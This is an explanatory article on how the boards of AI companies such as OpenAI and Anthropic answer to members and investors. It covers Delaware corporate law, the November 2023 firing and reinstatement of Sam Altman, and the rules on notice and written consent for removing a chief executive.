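# How the boards of frontier AI companies answer to their members and investors

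## To whom does the board of an AI company answer?

A board of directors holds final authority over a corporation. It appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss senior managers. In most companies, the stockholders elect the directors and can vote them out. Some frontier AI companies (the "labs" that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) work differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity and still has a nonprofit at its head. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. Both companies have raised billions of dollars from investors (those who buy equity mainly for financial return), and both say their mission is to benefit humanity, which could cost those investors money.

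Both companies are Delaware entities, so Delaware law largely settles what their directors owe and to whom.

### What directors do, and how they gain and lose their seats

Section 141 of Delaware's corporation statute places a corporation's business under the direction of its board. By default, a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of six, four directors can meet and three of them can bind the company. Directors mostly supervise. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, spoke of the board's ability to "effectively supervise the company", a remark that the advocacy group Public Citizen quoted to California's attorney general.

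Stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. If a company doesn't hold the election, the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one. Between elections, the holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director without giving a reason. Directors generally cannot remove one another. *Avoiding Tripwires*, by the law firm Thompson Hine, describes removal as a power of stockholders alone.

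There are exceptions. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders normally need cause to remove one early. A company's charter, the certificate of incorporation it files with the state, can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. OpenAI's nonprofit now appoints the directors of the for-profit business through such a class, Class N common stock, under terms the company agreed with the California Department of Justice (2025).

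Investors in start-ups usually take power over the board for themselves. Under the standard bargain described in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a venture capital firm buys preferred stock, which carries extra rights, and insists on board seats because the investment is risky. Venture firms with enough stock control the whole board, and through it the hiring and firing of executives and any sale of the company. At NetScaler, a start-up the paper cites, a single venture firm ended up owning 60% of the company and a founder 3%.

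Besides facing elections, directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward the company and those it is run for. Care mostly means getting properly informed before deciding. Loyalty means acting in good faith and not for private advantage. Section 102(b)(7), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, weakens the duty of care by letting a company write into its certificate that directors who were merely careless owe no damages. The clause cannot protect a director who was disloyal or acted in bad faith.

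### Four legal forms

How far these rules apply depends on the kind of organisation. OpenAI alone has used three of the four forms below.

| Form | Who elects the directors | Who can sue them | Whose interests they must serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders | Stockholders | The company and its stockholders' financial interests |
| Nonprofit corporation | Members, who may be the directors themselves | The state attorney general; members, on the corporation's behalf | The charitable purpose |
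| Limited liability company (LLC) | Whoever the company's agreement names | Owners, within limits the agreement can set | The company and its owners, unless the agreement puts something else first |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Stockholders, or a class of stock that the charter names | Stockholders, but over the balancing duty only those above a minimum holding | A balance of stockholders, people affected and a stated public benefit |

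In an ordinary corporation, directors may consider employees or the public only so far as doing so helps stockholders financially. A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, and state attorneys general protect its purpose. For example, in 2025 Delaware's attorney general would not clear OpenAI's restructuring until the company had committed to keep the nonprofit in control of the new business, according to Delaware News (2025).

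An LLC is governed mainly by its operating agreement. It need not have a board, and section 18-1101 of the Delaware Code (2026) lets the owners expand, restrict or eliminate the fiduciary duties of whoever manages it. If the agreement doesn't address these duties, courts apply the duties of care and loyalty from corporate law, as the law firm Weil's *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in LLC Operating Agreement* explains. Until 2025, OpenAI used this flexibility to run its business through an LLC whose agreement put the charitable mission above all else. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation, objected that the new company's directors would have no such overriding duty unless the company wrote one into its certificate of incorporation.

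By default, PBC directors have a duty to balance several interests. Section 362, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, defines the PBC as a for-profit corporation whose managers must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate. The section does not rank or weight these interests, so a board can lawfully give up profit for safety or decide in a particular case to put profit first.

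Few people can challenge the balance that directors strike. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so a bystander injured by an AI product cannot sue them for balancing badly. Directors satisfy their duty to stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can bring a claim over balancing, or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a hypothetical lab worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock while the company is private, but only $2 million once it is listed.

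The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) details the first court decision on how these rules work in a sale of control, issued in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Two of its lenders, which already held about a quarter of its common stock, offered a rescue loan with the right to convert debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would have raised the lenders' stake to about 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that approved the deal, mainly for not looking hard enough for a better one.

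Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must follow a process reasonably designed to get the best price, a rule known as *Revlon* after the case that established it. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule is incompatible with the duty to balance, and dismissed the suit. The stockholders had challenged only the search for a better price, and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the students or the public benefit. Cook left open whether some adapted form of close review might apply to PBCs in future, and one ruling about a student lender is limited evidence of how a court would decide a dispute over an AI lab. Still, an investor who complains that a PBC's board accepted less than it could have got now starts from a weak position.

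### What "member" means

The word "member" causes more trouble in this subject than any other, because it has three meanings and OpenAI's history involves all of them.

In an LLC, a member is an owner. OpenAI (2020) told California that its nonprofit controlled the business through its "sole membership" in an LLC, and OpenAI (2023) used "Members" in the same sense in the agreement of another LLC, through which investors held their stakes. In everyday speech and in Delaware's statute, a "member of the board" is a director. In a nonprofit corporation, a member is a person entitled to elect the directors, as the members of a sports club choose its committee each year. Such members are the closest equivalent a nonprofit has to voting stockholders.

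OpenAI's founding documents conflict on whether its nonprofit had members who could elect the directors. The documents are public because OpenAI had to register as a charity with California's attorney general. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes a certificate of incorporation from December 2015 and bylaws in force from January 2016. Under the certificate, the corporation "shall not have any members", but under the bylaws the directors are the members, and their membership begins and ends with their time on the board. This rule comes from the bylaws in the 2017 filing, though legal scholars sometimes attribute it to a "2017 certificate".

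OpenAI's bylaws gave the members the exclusive right to elect directors, remove them with or without cause, set their number, and amend the bylaws. The members and directors were the same people, so the board elected itself, and a director seeking another year could vote in that election alongside a few colleagues. Directors could also vote as members to remove a colleague from the board, a power that directors of an ordinary company lack. In November 2023 Sam Altman lost both his job as chief executive and his seat on the board.

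On its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020), OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had members and whether members, stockholders or other persons could elect anyone to its governing body. Read literally, these answers contradict the bylaws, but they fit them in substance because nobody outside the board had a vote. Under Delaware law, a nonprofit corporation should have members, but its acts remain valid if it has none. The same return lists eight directors, one more than the 2016 bylaws allowed, so the directors, who alone could amend the bylaws, had presumably done so by then.

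### Being sued and being removed

A board can be accountable in two ways. It has legal accountability to anyone who can take it to court, and functional accountability to anyone who can remove its directors. The term "functional accountability" comes from *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), which uses it for investors' power to replace the people in charge.

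An investor can have the right to sue a board for breach of fiduciary duty without the power to replace it, or the reverse. Suppose she owns 5% of a PBC whose charter lets a trust elect every director. If the directors approve a deal in which they have a personal stake, she can sue them. If they only make choices she thinks are foolish, she can do nothing, because she has no vote in electing them. Now suppose she invests instead in an LLC whose agreement lets her dismiss the managers at any time but eliminates their fiduciary duties. She can replace them, but she cannot recover damages for breach of fiduciary duty.

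Investors in OpenAI's LLC seem to have been unable to hold the nonprofit's directors to account, either by enforcing a duty or by removing them. OpenAI never published the LLC's agreement, but Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors had no obligation except to pursue the mission, and only the directors could remove a director. OpenAI had warned each investor that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

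### Authority against accountability

The usual argument for a board that investors cannot remove is that removable directors cannot hold out against pressure for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives a version of this argument from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. A bidder offers to buy a company at a premium, planning to raise profits by doing something harmful that the present board refuses to do. Small stockholders may dislike the harm, but none owns enough shares to decide the outcome, so none feels responsible and most sell. Directors foresee this and, to keep their seats, adopt the harmful policy before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift", and the remedies they suggest move power away from stockholders, for instance to a board that stockholders cannot easily replace.

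That remedy leaves nobody able to correct the board when it is wrong. Fried and Reiter call such self-appointed directors "agents without principals". A company can tie directors' pay to profit, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it cannot reward them for pursuing the mission well. Critics of the labs mostly fear that these directors will do too little and give way to investors. Fried and Reiter add that they may do too much, harming both the investors and the mission. Giving investors a way to remove directors reduces the risk that they do too much but increases the risk that they give way to investors.

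Directors with secure seats may still not be independent. According to *Amoral Drift*, the main pressure on labs comes from outside the stockholders' meeting, from employees whose pay includes equity and from technology companies that supply computing power. Neither group needs a vote to make a board's position impossible, because employees can leave and suppliers can withhold computing power.

### Why the labs chose unusual forms

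In 2017 Altman explained OpenAI's nonprofit status by saying "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later quoted this line against the company's restructuring. Humanity as a whole does not elect directors, sue them or pay for computer chips. OpenAI's certificate ruled out capital stock and forbade any private person to benefit from its income, so the nonprofit had no shares or profits to offer investors. It received $33.6 million in contributions in 2019, the year Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, roughly thirty times as much. To take Microsoft's money, OpenAI moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's directors controlled.

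OpenAI therefore got its structure by adding investors to an organisation designed to have none. Anthropic's founders started with a for-profit company and chose to add the trust, along with a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders override the trust.

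## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive?

Four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. They had the legal power to do so, and no investor or employee could vote to stop them. By the following Wednesday they had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

Most of the evidence about those days came out later, first in a law firm's 2024 review and then in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018 and accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Most of the people involved testified under oath in that case. Musk lost in May 2026, when the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed the claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

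### What investors had bought

The for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI set up in 2019 capped its investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it might never make a profit and that its mission came before making one, and it advised them to think of their money as a donation.

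Microsoft invested in 2019, 2021 and 2023. By the third deal it had committed up to $13 billion, and press reports usually put its stake in the for-profit business at 49%. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) gives the terms that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described in court. Microsoft received a share of profits, an exclusive licence to sell products built on OpenAI's technology (though OpenAI could still sell its own) and the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI. It could also take part in "major decisions" that affected the commercial use of the technology, but it had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. Whatever the right to take part in major decisions covered, the directors did not consult Microsoft before they dismissed Altman.

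Tasha McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, testified that the company had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In her view, this structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

### How four directors came to act

The board had six directors in the autumn of 2023. Three worked for OpenAI. They were Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The directors from outside the company were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

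Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said he had not been planning it, because it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession. Four votes on the six-person board were now enough to remove Altman as both chief executive and director, because the directors were the nonprofit's members and could remove one another.

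Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported Toner's testimony that the decision began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns. The outside directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

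### From Friday to Wednesday

Altman learned of the decision on a video call at noon on 17 November. Brockman wrote on X that evening that Sutskever had texted Altman the night before to arrange the call, that every director except Brockman was on it, and that Sutskever told Altman he was fired and the news would go out very soon. Minutes later, Brockman joined a second call and learned that he was losing his board seat but could keep his job. Murati, the directors' choice as interim chief executive, had known since the previous night, and Microsoft got a few minutes' warning.

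The vote to remove Altman had been 4–0. In its public announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave the reason in one sentence, without examples: a review by the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors' work.

Accounts conflict on whether Brockman resigned or the board removed him. The announcement said he was "stepping down as chairman" and staying at the company. OpenAI's later summary of the law firm's review refers to his "removal" from the board. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports that the directors forced him off the board and he then quit as president. This last version reconciles the other two. The announcement listed the four remaining directors without Brockman, so he had lost his seat as well as the chair, and he chose to quit his job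 that evening. By the end of the day, three more departures had been reported, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

On Saturday Microsoft and venture capital firms, including Thrive Capital, began pressing the directors to reinstate Altman, and some investors took legal advice about suing. Microsoft also prepared in case the effort failed. Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the firing it had a plan to move OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff into a Microsoft organisation, The American Bazaar reported. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

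According to Sutskever, the directors briefly considered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said Toner told the board about it that weekend, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the discussions ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. This is one participant's memory after two years, and he was vague on several other points.

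He also remembered a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. The remark shocked many employees, but it followed from the documents that investors had signed, which ranked the mission above the business. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, though not these. (Some legal scholars argue that the directors came close to defeating their own purpose.)

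The pressure on the directors also grew more personal. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried an "intimidation" tactic on her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

Murati was interim chief executive for two days. She had been pushing to reinstate Altman and Brockman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, and on Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the company that became the video-streaming service Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new research group. Microsoft then offered a job to every OpenAI employee.

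On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 staff signed a letter threatening to take up that offer unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chairman in the settlement, later said that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman back. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to fire Altman. At trial he said he had feared that the upheaval would destroy OpenAI, and called switching sides "a Hail Mary". Nadella told interviewers that Monday that OpenAI's governance would have to change. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying that "surprises are bad".

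The directors gave in late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not, for the time being, their board seats. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Some reports say Toner and McCauley resigned, and others say Altman's side ousted them. Both descriptions are fair, because nobody outside the board could remove them, but their departure was one of the concessions needed to keep the company together.

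### The WilmerHale review

The new board promised an investigation. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to his firing, and that the board's one-sentence public explanation accurately described its decision and reasons. It also found that the decision had not been caused by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. The directors had believed that removing Altman would ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

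WilmerHale's findings on procedure were harsher. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. It concluded that firing him was within the board's "broad discretion" but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last phrase is a limited finding, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing compels it to. WilmerHale did not say that the directors had been wrong. Taylor told reporters that the review found that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Still, OpenAI treated the result as a vindication. The board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and gave Altman back a seat alongside three new directors.

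The review calls for some caution, partly because Taylor and Summers, who commissioned it, had joined the board in the deal that reinstated Altman and would have found it awkward to reopen that deal. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence but had been too far removed to judge the investigation. A bigger problem is that the published summary does not describe anything Altman told the directors or kept from them. An outsider can learn from it that trust broke down, but not whether the directors were right to stop trusting Altman.

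### What the former directors said

Toner gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview, which the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* transcribes. The directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched in November 2022. Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Several times he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. After Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

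These examples are not equally serious. OpenAI had framed ChatGPT internally as a low-key research preview, as one reader of the post pointed out, and its underlying model had been open to outside developers since March, so executives may not have thought the launch worth reporting to the board. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on the interview, established that Toner was accusing Altman of withholding information about ChatGPT and the fund, not of lying about them. The accusation over her paper is far more serious, because a chief executive who deceives some directors to remove another is choosing his own supervisors. There was also an honest case against Toner. Sutskever thought her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and had at one point supported her leaving.

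Toner believed that no single episode explained the decision. In her account, Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for each one, but after years of this the four directors could no longer believe what he told them. She testified at trial to "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified to similar doubts and to "repeated crisis events". Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

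WilmerHale found that safety concerns had not driven the decision. Toner said Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, and Sutskever's memo accused him of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI. These accounts can be consistent with WilmerHale's finding, because the directors complained that they could not rely on the person who told them whether products were safe, and do not claim to have found a dangerous product. WilmerHale seems to have counted this complaint under loss of trust. For a board whose whole purpose was to keep AI development safe, though, there is little difference between the two concerns. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board should not accept unreliable information from its chief executive, and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying him, and he was answering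 on the assumption that their version of the facts was true.

### How well the directors had prepared

Sutskever's deposition is the most damaging evidence about the board's preparation, partly because he had wanted Altman gone. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. OpenAI's lawyer, who asked the questions, had every reason to make the old board look careless, and Sutskever still held OpenAI stock and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But many of his answers also reflected badly on him.

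Sutskever had checked almost none of the memo. In one passage, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about their colleague Jason Kwon's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, should go before an internal safety body. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He admitted that he had only thought he knew whether Altman supported sending it for review.

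Another passage stated that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has since said that Altman was not fired, but had to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and chose OpenAI.

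The memo also suggested people the directors might want to interview. Sutskever recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

None of this shows that the accusations were false. Murati repeated the central one under oath, and Toner and McCauley had dealt with Altman themselves for years. But the directors lacked incidents that they had checked and could defend in public.

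### Why formal power failed

OpenAI's bylaws let the directors choose its chief executive, but the company was worth little without its staff, who had jobs available elsewhere.

Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the turmoil put the sale in doubt. Sutskever's stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), though he denied worrying about his equity that weekend. There is no way to tell how many of the 700 signed for money and how many because they wanted Altman back. Toner said employees believed the only options were Altman's return or the end of the company, and that many were afraid to oppose him. The letter made that fear worse because everyone could see who had not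 signed.

Threats of mass resignation usually fail because the people who resign lose their pay and the tools of their work. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees removed most of that risk. Microsoft could pay everyone, it already ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and it had a licence to the technology. Nadella didn't particularly want to hire them. He was "very worried" that employees would all leave, which he thought would be bad for both companies, The American Bazaar reported, and he testified that he wanted to help Altman return. But the offer had its effect even if no one accepted it, because Microsoft, an investor with no vote, could now make the directors' decision unworkable by hiring OpenAI's employees.

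The directors might have kept the support of some staff, or at least gained some time, if they had explained why they fired Altman. Nadella said he never got "a specific answer" about the reason, according to the Financial Times article *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. He guessed at jealousy or poor communication and called the affair "amateur city". Employees had little more information than he did, and they heard Altman's side directly from him.

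Murati, who had supplied much of the board's evidence and was now running the company, was the best-placed person to make its case, but she did not. Her texts with Altman from that time show her telling him how things were going ("Sam this is very bad"). According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner said that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In her deposition, Toner said that Murati had no interest in explaining to her team how her own conversations had contributed to the firing.

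### Could the directors have warned anyone?

The directors defend their secrecy by saying that Altman would have blocked them. Toner said they expected him to go to war with the board if he got any hint of the plan, so they could tell almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever had kept the memo from him for the same reason, saying that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". This fear was reasonable. The majority was four to two, so they would have lost it if one director had changed sides, and Toner believed that Altman was already working to remove her. Altman also rallied support quickly in the days after he found out.

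The most telling criticism of how the directors handled the firing comes from people with some sympathy for them. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* argues that if Altman lied to change the board's membership, the directors absolutely had to fire him, but it calls the way they did it a massive blunder. They had discussed firing him for weeks without a leak. In that time they could have drafted a full explanation, asked the executives who had complained for statements on the record, and picked a date that did not threaten the share sale. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who thought the firing was a mistake but not an unreasonable one, argued that once the directors fired Altman, they owed everyone with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation. Secrecy explains why Altman heard nothing before noon on Friday, but not why employees and Microsoft had heard so little by Monday.

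A detailed public case would have exposed Murati as a source and rested on claims that nobody had verified, which partly explains why the board did not make one. Checking those claims beforehand would have meant talking to more people, any of whom might have warned Altman. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in his memo, he said "It didn't occur to me" rather than citing that risk.

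## How quickly may a board lawfully act?

Delaware law sets no waiting period for dismissing a chief executive. Directors who meet validly can do it in minutes, without giving the chief executive a hearing first. Arranging a valid vote takes time, though, because an informal agreement among a few directors has no legal force. Directors must either vote at a meeting or sign a written consent, and both methods have rules about who has to know.

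### Calling a meeting

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* covers quorums and votes but, as the law firm DLA Piper notes, requires no prior notice of a board meeting. Under Delaware case law, directors need no notice of regular meetings, which a board holds on a schedule, but a special meeting, called for a particular occasion, is unlawful unless every director has had due notice. The Delaware Supreme Court restated both rules in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (2014). The company's bylaws determine how much notice is due and who can call a special meeting.

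OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let the president or any two directors call a special meeting. Every director had to get 48 hours' notice in person, by phone or by email, or four days' notice by post. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but not the purpose. Fortune (2023) noted that it was unusual for Greg Brockman, the chairman, not to have known about the meeting to fire Sam Altman, since chairs usually decide when a board meets. These bylaws, however, gave a chairman no say in when the board met.

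Directors can attend by phone or video as long as they can all hear one another. A director who attends waives any objection to the notice, however short, unless he comes to object at the start that the meeting is unlawful. He can also waive notice in writing, even after the meeting, but he does not waive it by missing a meeting nobody told him about.

Bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the directors, but OpenAI's bylaws kept it at a majority. The four directors could therefore have met and won the vote without the other two present, though they would still have had to give them two days' notice.

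### Deciding without a meeting

Written consent is quicker, but the rules depend on who is signing. Under section 141(f) of the Delaware Code, directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent, so one director can block the action by refusing to sign. Under section 228, stockholders and the members of a nonprofit corporation can act without a meeting or prior notice once enough of them have signed to win a vote at a meeting where everyone was present, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The company must promptly tell those who did not sign afterwards.

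The usual explanation for the difference is that directors are supposed to deliberate, so a dissenter should get the chance to change minds, while stockholders are free to vote for whatever suits them. As a result, the owners of 51% of a company's shares can often remove a director in an afternoon, though a stockholders' meeting to do the same would require at least ten days' notice.

A board's remaining directors cannot always act, even unanimously. In one Delaware case, Farley was the only remaining director on a board with three seats. He awarded himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. He could not have formed a quorum at a meeting, and the court held that he could not avoid the quorum requirement by signing a consent alone.

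### Losing a job and losing a seat

A chief executive is an officer, and the statute lets the bylaws or the board set officers' terms. Under OpenAI's bylaws, officers served "at the pleasure of the Board", which could remove them with or without cause. A removed officer with an employment contract is still entitled to what the contract provides, such as severance pay, but not to keep the job.

The power to remove a director normally belongs to those who elect or appoint directors. OpenAI's bylaws allowed the board to remove a director only if the certificate of incorporation permitted it, and the 2015 certificate didn't. The Court of Chancery can also remove a director, but only after a felony conviction connected with the director's duties or a judgment that the director breached the duty of loyalty. Even then, the court must find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is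 needed to prevent irreparable harm.

A board that fires its chief executive often has to keep him as a director. Eldon Klaassen, the founder of the software company Allegro, stayed on its board after his fellow directors dismissed him, and joined the committee that dealt with his successor's pay. Altman lost his job and his board seat at the same time because OpenAI's directors could also vote as members.

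### Four directors against two

Suppose four of a board's six directors want to dismiss the chief executive, who is one of the other two. They don't want either of those two to find out beforehand.

| Route | What it needs | Can the four use it in secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meeting | A date already in the calendar | Yes, because the agenda need not mention the dismissal. They cannot remove a director this way |
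| Special meeting | Notice to all six | They can hide the purpose but not the meeting. They cannot remove a director this way |
| Directors' written consent | Six signatures | No |
| Stockholders' written consent | Holders of a majority of the votes | Only if those holders cooperate. It can remove directors |
| Members' written consent, where the directors are the members | Four signatures | Yes. It can remove directors |

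Very few boards can use the last route, but OpenAI's could have, going by the text of its 2016 bylaws. The four directors would first sign a document, as members, removing their two colleagues from the board, which would also end the colleagues' membership. The four would then be the whole board, so they could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous consent in a second document. Farley's difficulty would not arise, because four directors are a quorum of a six-seat board. The four would not have to tell anyone else until they had signed both documents.

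A court might have found problems with this. OpenAI's certificate stated that the corporation had no members, which puts the first document in doubt. The directors may also have changed the bylaws between 2016 and 2023.

The 2016 bylaws and the public accounts don't show which route OpenAI's directors took. The vote was 4–0, so it cannot have been a written consent of all six directors. Fan and Nguyen write that Brockman "was not part of the meeting", which suggests a special meeting. If that is right, and if the 48-hour rule still applied, the vote had a serious defect. Altman, who got a text the night before, arguably waived notice by joining the video call, but Brockman got no notice and was not on the call, so he did not waive it. The facts would fit a pair of written consents equally well, if the call served only to tell Altman the result. The directors had lawyers, who would probably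 have recommended the consents after reading those bylaws, but this is a guess.

Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that witnesses at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accused the board of following bad legal advice, while outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause of the ouster. Section 225 would have let Altman or Brockman ask the Court of Chancery whether their removal was valid, but they had little reason to do so because both had their jobs back within five days.

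### What directors owe a colleague they plan to fire

Klaassen, who had founded Allegro in 1984 and still held most of its common stock, did go to court. Two investment firms had put in $40 million, and their representatives held two of the five board seats. After several years of missed targets, all four other directors wanted him out. One of them told him in July 2012 that three votes could remove him, and in September two warned him that his job was in danger.

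By mid-October the four had decided to dismiss Klaassen at the regular board meeting on 1 November. They held two conference calls to prepare and had a law firm draft the resolution. They chose not to tell him, because he still had access to the company's bank accounts, intellectual property and staff. One director, Raymond Hood, emailed him a false reason for the company's general counsel to attend. Near the end of the meeting the directors asked Klaassen to step outside, and when he came back they told him he was being replaced. They then voted, with Klaassen abstaining, and Hood became interim chief executive.

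Klaassen argued that he should have had notice of the plan. The court disagreed, reasoning that directors need no notice of a regular meeting and so need no notice of what will come up at one. The conference calls didn't count as secret special meetings, because the directors took no official action until they voted on 1 November. Directors can therefore plan together and leave a colleague out, provided that the formal decision follows the rules. On this reasoning, Ilya Sutskever's talks with OpenAI's three outside directors, which the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describes, were also lawful.

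His other complaint was that they had deceived him. The court wrote that Delaware's courts "do not approve the use of deception" in running a corporation, but it never decided whether Hood's email amounted to deception. It held that deceiving a director makes a decision at most voidable, meaning that it stands unless somebody entitled to object gets a court to set it aside. A void decision never had any effect. Klaassen lost because a person can lose the right to challenge a voidable decision by going along with it. He had helped Hood settle in, negotiated to become a consultant under him and signed a document that treated Hood as chief executive. He didn't call his removal invalid until seven months later.

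Breaking a notice rule may put a board's decision at greater risk than lying would. The lower court had suggested that a decision is void if the directors failed to give the notice their bylaws require, but only voidable if the lack of notice was merely unfair. The Supreme Court neither approved nor rejected that test, but it discussed an earlier case in which a board passed a resolution at a special meeting that one director knew nothing about. The directors tried to ratify the resolution at a second meeting, which the missing director attended, but the Court of Chancery held that they couldn't. If OpenAI's board voted at a special meeting without telling Brockman, the same objection would have applied to its decision.

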